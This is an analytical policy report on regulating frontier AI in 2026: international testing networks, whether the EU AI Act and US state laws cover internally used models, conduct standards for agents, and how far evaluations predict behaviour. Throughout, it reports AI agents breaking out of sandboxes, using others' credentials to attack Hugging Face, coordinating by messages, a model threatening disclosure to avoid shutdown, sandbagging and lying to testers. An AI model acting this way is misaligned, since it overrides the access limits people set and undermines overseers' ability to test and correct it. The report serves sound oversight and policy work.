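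Government testers from nine countries and the EU set up a network of AI safety institutes in 2024. Its members included the United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not China. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which better describes its work of comparing methods and running joint tests. One joint test in 2025 examined how AI agents handled sensitive information, fraud and cyber security in several languages.

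The network can't require anything of a developer. Its main value is that a test result from Singapore could mean the same thing in London, which would make it easier for countries to base legal duties on such tests. This cooperation is fragile: in September 2026 the United States asked companies to keep their new models from another member.

Burnham hopes to reach a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when the United Kingdom chairs the G20 group of major economies in 2027. It would commit governments to human control of AI, quick reporting of incidents and independent checks on developers. President Trump has dismissed worldwide AI regulation as a "globalist scheme", so a binding treaty looks unlikely for now.

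The United States and China have taken a smaller step. After a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping in September 2026, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers to AI. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to set up a separate channel for AI incidents. The Greek trade publication InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the announcement gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would count or what each side would share.

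The channel was still a plan on 10 November, when US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a speech about it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, quotes him in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could eventually influence what each country asks of its own developers, but neither the dialogue nor the channel binds companies.

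Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room for cooperation* expect the channel to cover different kinds of incident. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects a warning when an autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face incident would probably fit Triolo's description but not Chan's.

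Triolo adds that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, because neither can warn the other about an incident it hasn't heard of. OpenAI got its decisive alert eight days after its agents began to attack Hugging Face. If the agents had attacked a hospital network in Shanghai instead, the Chinese authorities might have known about it a week before anyone in Washington.

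## Do the rules reach models used only inside the company?

The rules in California, New York and Illinois clearly cover models that a developer uses only in-house, although they require little more than a plan and a regular summary. The AI Act probably covers an unreleased version of a model already on sale in the EU. It is unclear whether the Act covers a wholly new model, and the answer may depend on who uses the model and where.

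### Why in-house use matters

Developers usually use their strongest models internally before outsiders can. Delaney and colleagues report that OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for about six months before its release. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. Anthropic then gave the model to a small group of cybersecurity partners and planned no general release, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws.

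In-house models may also have fewer safeguards. For research and testing, developers keep "helpful-only" versions without the filters that make a public model refuse dangerous requests. OpenAI ran its July test without some of its usual protections, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model OpenAI had never released.

The third difference is access. A customer's office assistant can reach mailboxes and ledgers, but a developer's own agents may work on its security controls and on the code that trains the next model. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a report from Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, Stix and colleagues point out that in-house agents may need permission to change their own training or the systems that monitor them. They add that giving agents more autonomy speeds up work but reduces human oversight. Their main concern is a feedback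 loop in which models help to build more capable successors faster than people can check them. An agent that tampered with training data could then pass a fault on to models that the public uses.

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, add that in-house use is "upstream" of release. A company's private decisions about its best models determine which products appear later, and when. Outsiders can test a public model and complain about it, but they can't do this with a model used only inside the company.

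### When is a model "on the market"?

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models normally begin when a provider places a model on the market. Article 3 defines this as first supplying the model for distribution or use on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. A developer that uses a model only inside the company does not seem to have supplied it in this sense.

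Two provisions support that view. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market or into service, and OpenAI's July exercise was plainly a test. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it hardly fits a sandbox test that went wrong. The definition of a general-purpose model in Article 3(63) also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release.

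Recital 97 suggests that the rules can reach models used only inside the company. It treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. The recital exempts "purely internal processes", but only if they are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", so their developers may not be able to use this exemption at all.

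Recital 114 and the Code of Practice require providers to manage systemic risk over a model's whole lifecycle, including its development. This wording addresses what a provider must do before releasing a model that the Act covers, but it doesn't settle whether the Act covers a model used only in-house. Pistillo (2025) separates these two questions in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*.

### Three readings of the Act

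The Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law is a scholarly project that sets out rival interpretations of the Act's rules for models. Its general editor, Christoph Winter, writes in *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (Institute for Law & AI, 2026) that many of the most important provisions have more than one reasonable reading. Pistillo wrote his analysis for the Commentary but published it before anyone had reviewed it. He works for Apollo Research, which had already warned about in-house use.

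On the narrow reading, the Act imposes no duties on a company for an in-house model until the model is released. Article 2(1) mentions both "placing on the market" and "putting into service" for AI systems, but only "placing on the market" for general-purpose models. Because both terms appear in the same sentence, lawmakers presumably omitted "putting into service" for models deliberately.

Pistillo prefers a broader reading based on the system around the model. Under the Act, a provider can put a system into service by supplying it for its own use in the EU. Frontier developers rarely use a model in-house without adding tools and permissions, which make it part of an AI system. If staff in a Dublin office use that system, the developer has put it into service, and under recital 97, the model inside it then counts as placed on the market. Article 55 would apply from that day, even if no customer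 ever had access to the model.

The last step is the weakest because it relies on a recital, and a recital cannot override an article. Pistillo himself uses that rule to reject a reading of recital 109 that would exempt more research models. But recital 97 arguably explains what "placing on the market" means without contradicting the definition. Pistillo also makes a good argument that, on the narrow reading, the Act could regulate a simple in-house tool for screening job applicants but impose no Article 55 duties for the company's most capable model.

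The European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as placed on the market if its provider uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or that affect people's rights in the EU. A model that writes most of the code for its developer's chatbot might meet this test, while one that summarises staff meetings probably would not. This guidance does not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on it.

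Developers might also cite Article 2(6), which exempts models developed and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A company could claim that an agent that automates AI research qualifies. Pistillo thinks the exemption is much narrower, because recital 25 distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at products. He finds a similar distinction in REACH, the EU's law on chemicals. There, scientific research means work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, while product research includes scaling up production. By analogy, the exemption would cover a small model that researchers train to deceive so that they can study deception, but not a model that makes the next product cheaper to train.

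Pistillo admits that the comparison has limits. CERN's particle accelerator is a huge scientific project, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. Much AI research also produces both general knowledge and better products, so a test based on purpose alone would be easy to dispute.

### A new version and a new model

Suppose a developer releases a model in the EU in March, then trains it further on long hacking tasks in June and keeps the result in-house. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat the in-house version as the same model. In the Commission's view, a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, the main stage of training that builds its general abilities. It includes everything the provider later develops from that run, before or after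 release.

The model has therefore been on the market since March, and the developer can no longer rely on Article 2(8). It must continuously assess and reduce systemic risk, including any risk the June version adds, such as breaking out of sandboxes more often, even if it never sold that version. A court might find this definition of a model too broad, but until then developers have good reason to follow it.

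Now suppose the developer starts pre-training a model from scratch in January, finishes in May and gives it to its engineers as a coding agent in June. This is a new model. If the developer plans to sell it in the EU, then under the guidelines it should estimate the compute before the run starts, so the two weeks for notifying the Commission can begin before training does. The guidelines also require the developer to comply from the moment the model qualifies, which could be months before release.

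The position is much less clear if the developer never plans to sell the model:

| Stage | Narrow reading | Commission's guidance | Pistillo's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and testing, January to May | No duties | Probably no duties | Probably no duties |
| Coding agent used by engineers in Dublin | No duties | Duties if the agent is essential to a product or service, or affects people's rights | Duties, unless the agent serves only scientific research |
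| Coding agent used only by engineers in San Francisco | No duties | Unclear | Duties if people in the EU use its output |

GPT-5.6 Sol was already public when OpenAI ran its July 2026 test, so if OpenAI sells it in the EU, the duty to manage its risks continued during the test. Whether that duty also covered the unreleased research model may depend on its pre-training run. If OpenAI built it from the same run as a model on sale, it would be in the same position as Sol. If it came from a separate run, OpenAI could argue that it was testing a prototype it never meant to release, which Article 2(8) exempts.

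On that argument, most of the agents would fall outside the Act because of a technical decision made long before the test, which may have nothing to do with how dangerous they were. The boundary between testing and use is also hard to enforce, because a company can describe its everyday use of an in-house system as research. Kwon and Casper list this as the first of three gaps in current rules.

### What the American states require

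The state laws avoid much of this difficulty because their duties apply to developers that train a frontier model, whether or not anyone can buy it. In all three states, large developers' frameworks must cover internal use. As Delaney and colleagues note, California and New York also expect developers to review their safeguards before deciding to use a model "extensively internally". A run with tens of thousands of agents is extensive, although a developer might argue that testing a model is different from using it.

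Developers don't have to publish a transparency report for a model they use only in-house. But large developers in California and New York must send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use to the state, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. California's summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to staff with a specific need to know. From 2028, the annual auditor in Illinois will be able to check whether a developer followed the part of its framework on internal use.

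Arnold and Llerena criticise limits that stop states from passing on what they learn about internal use. States often lack the expertise and resources to handle national security threats, so the federal government would usually have to act. A warning about a deceptive model is much less useful, they write, if it is "locked away in a state agency in Illinois". The limits protect trade secrets and security details, but a state could still protect these while sharing a report with federal officials under the same confidentiality rules.

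Elsewhere, in-house models are mostly unregulated. China's generative AI measures exempt them, and the United Kingdom has no law on frontier AI. It is unclear whether South Korea's safety duties cover a system that its developer never supplies to anyone.

### What an internal-use report could contain

Neither California nor New York specifies in any detail what these summaries must contain. Delaney and colleagues propose a common format that would also suit the EU Code, which asks signatories to describe how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Their proposal covers any in-house system riskier than everything the developer has released. A system could qualify because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a way that makes misbehaviour harder to rule out. Under this definition, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual protections could need a report even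 though the ordinary version was already on sale.

At the centre of each report is a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use. For misbehaviour by the model, the evidence would include:

- the share of programming tasks in the company's own code that the model can complete;
- results from tests that tempt the model to misbehave, and a log of unauthorised actions, including minor ones;
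- the model's permissions, and how much of its code goes into use without human review;
- the proportion of known bad behaviour that monitoring software catches, and how often it raises false alarms;
- results from trials in which a deliberately misaligned model tries to defeat the company's controls.

The developer would also have to give the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain any evidence it left out. Anthropic already publishes assessments that do some of this. A log of minor incidents would have been especially useful at OpenAI, where agents had been leaving one another notes since May.

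The developer would have 14 days to update the safety case if new evidence undermined it, and would otherwise report every three months. Even the 14-day deadline would have been too slow in July 2026. Responders found on 4 July that agents had taken control of an internal service, so an updated safety case would have been due on 18 July, five days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. The proposal would have helped more at the start, by requiring OpenAI to show that its monitoring worked before it ran so many copies of such a persistent model.

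The standard of safety is also debatable. Delaney and colleagues would ask whether in-house use adds meaningfully to the risk from AI systems that are already public. This test focuses on what is new about a model, but it also raises the acceptable level of risk whenever someone releases a more dangerous model.

### Secrecy, cost and the incentive not to look

A detailed report could help a thief or a rival by revealing how a company trains its models, who can copy the weights and which actions its monitors miss. Delaney and colleagues would therefore allow redactions in the public summary and put information about threats from employees in a confidential annex. They also advise companies to consider whether a misbehaving model could read the report and learn how to avoid detection. These are good reasons to restrict some details, but secrecy can also limit outside scrutiny. Arnold and Llerena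 point out that outside experts, including employees of rival companies, helped the public understand the Hugging Face incident by asking questions that officials might have missed.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers, which already run many of the necessary tests. But in-house models change constantly, so a full report on every experimental version would be unworkable. Delaney and colleagues would let a company report on its riskiest model, explain why its safety argument also holds for similar models, and reuse recent test results. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's argument that regular reports can save time and remove the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release. The state would also have to pay for staff who can tell a sound safety case from a poor one.

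The incentive not to look for problems is harder to deal with. If a company must report what its assessments find, but the law sets no minimum for those assessments, it can reduce its legal exposure by testing less. The quarterly summaries have this weakness. A developer that runs 50 tests for deception and finds six worrying results has more to explain than one that runs two tests and finds nothing. Arnold and Llerena suggest minimum requirements for assessments, and would let companies combine and anonymise some reports so that those that test the most are not penalised for it.

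The EU Code makes testing harder to avoid by requiring signatories to use state-of-the-art evaluations. But this requirement applies only to models within the Act's scope, so a developer has a reason to keep a risky prototype outside it. On Pistillo's reading, the developer could do so by withholding both the prototype and its output from everyone in the EU, and keep using the prototype in California with the same permissions.

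## What standards of conduct can a model be held to?

No European harmonised standard yet limits what a general-purpose model may do on its own initiative. Most standards available to companies today cover how to organise their work or test a product. The closest things to rules of conduct are developers' documents describing how their models should behave, and the laws that already bind people.

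### How a standard gets legal force

EU product laws usually set broad requirements and leave the technical detail to standards. Under Article 17 of the AI Act, for example, the provider of a high-risk system needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, checking and correcting its products. A firm that sells software for sorting CVs could devise its own procedures and defend them to a regulator. If it followed a harmonised standard instead, the regulator would have to presume that it complied, unless evidence showed otherwise.

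The European Commission explained the procedure in its reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions and opened an inquiry into AI standards in September 2025. The Commission first sends a request to one or more recognised standards organisations. For AI it chose CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Experts in their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, write a draft and put it out for public comment, a stage known as the enquiry. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and its own request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption applies only after that citation.

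Commission officials attend the committee's meetings and advise on the law, but they have no vote and do not draft the text. The European Parliament and the member states can object to a standard after it is cited.

### Where the European standards stand

One JTC 21 standard gives providers a presumption of conformity. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that the Commission has cited EN 18286, on quality management systems, as the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. It became applicable on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The presumption covers only Article 17, so a provider still has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on risk management, human oversight and robustness.

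A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site, reports 18 published JTC 21 standards and 35 in development. The published ones include background reports and a standard on the skills of professional AI ethicists. The drafts most relevant to a misbehaving agent went to enquiry in May 2026.

| Standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in the Official Journal |
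| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Draft, at enquiry since May 2026 |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | Draft, publication expected in January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft, publication expected in May 2027 |

iTeh Standards' catalogue entries show that the draft standard on logging, *prEN 18229-1*, reached the enquiry stage 15 months late, and the one on cybersecurity, *prEN 18282*, eight months late. Both could still be published before the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

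To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 that a draft with a positive enquiry result could skip the final vote. The committee would then deal with comments from the enquiry in the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). So if a reviewer pointed out that the risk management draft ignored agents that use passwords they come across, the standard could still be published unchanged.

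None of these standards addresses the duties of general-purpose model providers, because the Commission's request covers only high-risk systems. Article 40 of the Act also allows the Commission to request standards for general-purpose models. But the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that CEN and CENELEC postponed all new AI proposals outside the existing request until the committee has dealt with the comments on the requested drafts.

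Article 55(2) lets providers of the most capable models rely on the Code of Practice to show compliance until a standard for those models exists. The Commission first requested AI standards in 2023 and cited the first resulting standard in 2026. At that pace, the Code will probably remain the main measure of conduct for these models until at least 2029.

### Management, testing and conduct

A management standard governs how a company organises its work. The best known for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards organisations published in 2023. Clause 6.1.4 requires an organisation to have a process for assessing how its AI systems could affect individuals, groups and society. The software firm from the earlier examples could meet this clause by recording that its office assistant might use a partner's password, rating the risk as moderate and reviewing the entry every year,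 even if the assistant went on opening locked ledgers. Other clauses require the firm to correct departures from its own policies, so it could not ignore the problem indefinitely, but the firm writes those policies itself.

The Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, partly because the standard and the Act use "risk" differently. ISO's management standards generally treat risk as uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives, whereas the AI Act focuses on harm to people. EN 18286 uses the Act's sense of risk, but it too sets requirements for organisations. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as covering governance, documentation and control throughout a product's life.

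Guidance on the Code can have the same focus. *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report from DG CONNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, gives a detailed checklist for deciding who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks systemic risk. A developer could complete the checklist and still have agents that break out of their sandbox.

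A testing standard governs how to measure something. The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023, is mainly about management but includes items on testing. Under one of them, Measure 2.1, organisations should document their test sets, metrics and tools. A firm would meet it by documenting these for a test in which its assistant used stray passwords in 40 of 1,000 runs. Under Measure 2.6, a company should also show that the remaining risk is within its "risk tolerance", but each organisation decides how much risk it tolerates.

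A conduct standard would govern what the model does. Its central clause might be "do not exceed the authorised scope". The assistant that opened the locked ledger would breach this clause even if the firm's paperwork was good.

Such a clause would suit the EU system in one respect. Under the checklist the Commission uses to review standards, requirements should concern a product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of the company behind it. How often an agent leaves its permitted scope is a property of the product. But under the same checklist, tests should be reproducible and wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices, so a committee would have to define "authorised scope" precisely enough for two laboratories to agree on whether an agent had exceeded it.

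### NIST's work on agents

NIST has started on part of that problem. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public how to secure AI agents. The request covered attacks by outsiders but also mentioned models that game their instructions or pursue misaligned objectives without having been tampered with. In February NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative to encourage industry-led standards and shared technical protocols. Its cybersecurity centre also published a concept paper on how agents should identify themselves and prove what they have permission to do.

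For the office assistant, this work could lead to a digital permit that lists the ledgers it may open and the actions it may take. At present, if the assistant logs in with a partner's password, the accounting software records the login as the partner's. If agents had to present their own credentials, the software could refuse the assistant or at least record the attempt as the assistant's. The person who issued the permit would define its scope, and any attempt to act outside it would be a breach.

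A permit works best where every relevant system checks it. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used working credentials that belonged to other people, and a server that accepts such credentials can grant access without checking for a permit. A strict permit would also stop an agent at every step its owner had forgotten to list. Staff at an accountancy practice would soon tire of approving each new folder and might grant the assistant access to everything, which would let it delete 312 messages without exceeding its permit.

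### Developers' own rules

Some developers publish documents that describe how they want their models to behave. OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times. The Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above instructions from the business that builds a product, and the business's instructions above the user's. Later versions also describe a scope of autonomy for agents, which can set out the subgoals an agent may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it must stop.

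The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude relies more on judgement than on fixed rules. It compares the model with a conscientious professional who stays within what she has been asked and authorised to do. Under it, Claude should also avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked.

The words "would prohibit if asked" cover actions that a list of permissions doesn't mention. The clerk who asked for the September books never mentioned the partner's password, but she would surely have said no to using it. However, a tester has to guess what she would have said. Two reviewers would agree about the password, but they might disagree about an assistant that opened last year's ledger to check a figure.

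The developer decides what these documents contain and can change them at any time. The documents also do not cover every model. The Model Spec describes the intended behaviour of the models behind OpenAI's products, so it arguably did not apply to the unreleased research model that ran most of the agents in July 2026. Anthropic's constitution covers the company's general-access models but not some models it trains for special purposes.

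Outsiders can still compare a model's conduct with a published document. The AI Office, for example, could ask a signatory of the Code why its model's test results differ from the behaviour it intended, although a difference does not in itself breach the Code. The American state laws create liability for misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but a developer that describes how its model *should* behave has not promised that the model will behave that way.

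### Could existing law be the standard?

Legislatures and courts have already written many rules about what people may do with other people's computers, money and records. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers design agents to obey a broad set of these rules, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law. Such an agent would refuse an illegal order even from its owner. The main danger the article describes is the "AI henchman", an agent that breaks the law out of loyalty to the person it serves. The article also proposes that the law impose duties on agents without giving them rights or legal personality. The Code's entry on lawlessness follows a similar idea.

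The law already has a version of the clause about scope. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, applies to anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation or exceeds the access they have. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer had looked up a licence plate for money, in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because the law covers entering parts of a computer that are off limits, not misusing parts that are open.

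Under that test, an assistant that used a partner's password to open a locked ledger would have exceeded its access. An assistant with full access to a mailbox would not have done so by deleting 312 messages, although another part of the same law covers intentional damage. The attack on Hugging Face would be a clear violation if people had carried it out.

Criminal law also considers intent, and nobody knows whether a model can have intent in the legal sense. A conduct standard could avoid the question by covering only actions, or it could use the model's chain of thought as evidence of intent. One of the July agents, for example, wrote that the user had authorised only the target server, so it had at least identified the limit before other agents crossed it.

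*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, proposes that developers train models to comply with the content of legal rules, to interpret unclear instructions using courts' methods, and to use legal concepts as templates for relationships of trust. Kolt also co-wrote the analysis by Gardhouse and colleagues. The law of agency, which governs people who act on behalf of others, could help with unclear instructions. Under it, a human agent has authority to do what she reasonably believes her employer wants, judging by what the employer has said and done. A bookkeeper told to "close the September books" could reasonably open a September bank statement, but could not reasonably conclude that she may log in as a partner. The instruction "get it done, whatever it takes" would be harder to interpret, though few courts would read it as permission to commit a crime.

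The main attraction of law as a standard is that elected legislatures and independent courts made it, so a developer cannot rewrite it before a release. It has three weaknesses as a rule for models:

- Lawyers often disagree about what it means. American appeal courts were divided over "exceeds authorized access" for years before *Van Buren*.
- An agent in California may work on a ledger in Dublin and pay a supplier in Shanghai, under laws that conflict. Kolt and colleagues treat the choice of laws for a given system as an open research question.
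- Much misbehaviour is legal. A model that tells its developer's testers that it ran safety checks it had skipped probably commits no offence, whereas it would clearly violate the honesty rules in both developers' documents.

The disagreement among lawyers is the least serious of these problems. A model can avoid clear violations, such as the agents' copying of private code from Hugging Face, without settling disputed cases. Lawful lies to testers are a bigger problem because they undermine the tests that would show whether the model obeys the law. A standard for models would therefore need a rule on honesty towards overseers in addition to existing law.

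### How would anyone measure a breach?

Each possible source of the rule gives a different answer to who defines the scope, and each handles some cases badly.

| Source of the rule | Who defines the authorised scope | Evidence of a breach | A case it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital permit | The person or firm that runs the agent | An attempted action outside the permit | Deletions under a permit that is too broad |
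| Developer's document | The developer, with room for the user's wishes | A reviewer's judgement of the agent's record | An unreleased research model |
| Existing law | Legislatures and courts | Conduct that would be unlawful for a person | False reports to testers |

A standards committee could judge an agent by both its permit and the law that would apply to a person. To test this, the committee could build a simulated office with a locked ledger, leave a partner's password in an old email and give the agent 1,000 bookkeeping jobs. The permit would not cover the ledger, and the law would forbid a person to use the password, so every log-in with it would count as a breach. Two laboratories could run this test and get similar results, provided that the model did not recognise the test and behave better than usual.

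The committee would still have to choose a pass mark. A model that used the password in 2 of the 1,000 jobs might seem safe enough for one accountancy practice, but the same rate would produce about 60 breaches in a run of 30,000 agents. In July 2026, a single agent posted the Hugging Face credentials on the message board, and hundreds of others then joined the attack. A sensible limit would therefore depend on how many copies run at once and whether they can communicate. It would also have to distinguish between looking at last year's ledger and attacking another company, which would be equal in a simple count of breaches.

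### Who should write the standard?

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, made the complaint that led to the Ombudsman's inquiry. It argues that a few large companies dominate the writing of AI standards. It wants the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients and make the committee's minutes public. It bases its legal argument on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* (2024) it found an overriding public interest in access to them.

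The Commission replies that the second judgment covers finished standards after their citation, not drafts or minutes. It also says that more than half of JTC 21's experts are independent or come from civil society, public authorities and universities, a figure from a questionnaire by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness. The Commission has no official statistics, and the committee's membership list does not show whom the experts work for. The independent experts could also include consultants with corporate clients, which was one of the complaint's concerns. However, an association of small businesses leads the working group that writes the standards on risk and quality management, so large companies do not hold every important post.

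The Commission defends industry's role in setting standards mainly on the grounds that writing technical specifications takes specialist knowledge and that companies are the ones that will use them. Gardhouse and colleagues partly agree. They warn that industry's role could weaken the limits on agents, but they also find that governments struggle to pay for the expertise needed to set standards themselves.

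In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the draft AI standards and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements. That suggests the Commission can recognise a weak draft on risk management. Writing a good test for frontier agents is harder, because few people outside the developers have watched thousands of them at work.

On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho called for more openness in how EU standards for AI are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Openness would matter even more for a conduct standard than for a quality management standard. The developers' engineers may be the best people to build the simulated office, but deciding whether 2 breaches in 1,000 jobs are too many takes no special knowledge of AI. Under the committee's current rules,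 its working documents stay closed and participants may not, without consent, reveal who argued for what. If a developer's employee pressed for a looser limit, the accountancy practices that rely on that limit would have no way to find out.

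## Can evaluations tell a regulator how a model will behave?

Evaluations can only partly predict how a model will behave. An evaluation can show that a model misbehaves under certain conditions, or that it does so more often than an older model. It is much weaker evidence that the model will behave well in settings nobody tested. In tests published in September 2026, one model's rate of misbehaviour fell thirtyfold when the testers stated a rule more explicitly. Another group found that up to half of the same model's runs contained a stated suspicion that it was being tested.

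### What the AI Act and the Code require

Article 55(1)(a) of the AI Act requires systemic-risk models to be evaluated with standardised protocols and tools. It doesn't specify who should run the evaluations, or whether they should measure what a model can do or what it tends to do.

Appendix 3 of the Code of Practice, which the Future of Life Institute republishes, is more specific and requires evaluations to be scientifically rigorous. Their results must reflect the model and not a flaw in the test (internal validity), hold outside the test (external validity), and be reproducible by other people.

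Signatories must also use state-of-the-art methods to draw out what a model can do or tends to do (elicitation), such as giving it better tools or more computing time. Their effort must at least match a malicious user's, and their test conditions must match those in which they expect customers to use the model. For an office assistant, that means connecting the model to mailboxes and ledgers. Signatories must also minimise the risk that the model deceives the testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

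The testers need relevant expertise, such as a PhD or three years' work in the field. Where appropriate, the developer gives them the model's chain of thought, its internal calculations and a version with the fewest safeguards. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time to test for most risks. It doesn't explain in detail what "adequate access" means, and outside evaluators have typically had limited access, information and time.

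These standards apply to the full assessment that a company completes before release. The quick tests it runs during training are exempt.

### When a developer can skip outside testing

Appendix 3 also requires independent outside evaluators to test the model. The developer may not store or analyse their test runs without permission, which makes it harder to train a model to pass their tests. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) assesses eight developers against these clauses, including Meta, which declined to sign the Code.

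Under one of the two exceptions, a developer can do without outside evaluators if it looked for them early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, but it can still release the model.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an existing one. The existing model must have gone on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025 or have gone through the full assessment. The developer must also know the existing model well and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The new model qualifies if it creates no materially different risk scenario, scores at most marginally higher on short benchmarks, and has no known difference that would materially raise the risk.

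Those benchmarks measure only capabilities. A difference in propensities counts only if it is "known". Suppose a developer retrains a model to be more persistent, and its scores stay the same but it now leaves its sandbox twice as often. A developer that has measured this has to bring in outside evaluators, but one that never compared the two models' conduct can argue that it knows of no difference. The AI Office could answer that the Code requires signatories to consider propensities when they identify risks, but it would first have to notice the problem.

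### Why a tendency is harder to measure than an ability

One success is enough to demonstrate a capability. A model that breaks out of a sandbox once in 1,000 attempts has shown that it can. A propensity is a rate, so testers need many runs to estimate it.

Suppose a tester gives an office assistant 1,000 jobs in a simulated office where an old email contains a partner's password, and the assistant never uses the password. If it would use the password in a share *p* of such jobs, the chance of it never doing so in 1,000 jobs is (1 − *p*)^1000, which drops below 5% once *p* exceeds about 0.3%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%. A rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 cases in a million such jobs.

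A useful shortcut is to divide three by the number of clean runs.

| Clean test runs | Highest rate still plausible | Cases in a million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | About 3% | About 30,000 |
| 1,000 | About 0.3% | About 3,000 |
| 10,000 | About 0.03% | About 300 |
| 3,000,000 | About 0.0001% | About 1 |

The true rate may be zero. But the calculation also assumes that the runs are independent and that the test resembles later use. Runs aren't independent if agents leave one another messages. It is also hard to make a test resemble later use of a general-purpose model, because its developer can't foresee every office, instruction and set of permissions the model will encounter.

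Elicitation also works differently for capability and propensity. To measure capability, testers help the model as much as they can, because anything it manages with help is something it can do. Pushing a model this hard can distort a measurement of propensity. A model that attacks another company's servers after 50 failed attempts at an impossible task may be far less likely to do so during ordinary bookkeeping.

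Researchers disagree about how much such tests prove. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports on the dispute over experiments like the one in which Claude threatened to disclose personal information to avoid a shutdown. Lynch, who helped run that experiment, says that the researchers kept closing off the model's other options until the harmful one looked best, but that the model could still have accepted being replaced. That is a fair defence of the finding that Claude might make such a threat, but the experiment doesn't show how often it would do so in a real company.

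### The British institute's 122 runs

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) learned something about models' propensities while trying to measure their capabilities. It ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models to compare two simulated networks (AISI, *Incident Report*, 2026). It gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to find out the most the models could do.

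In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
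| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

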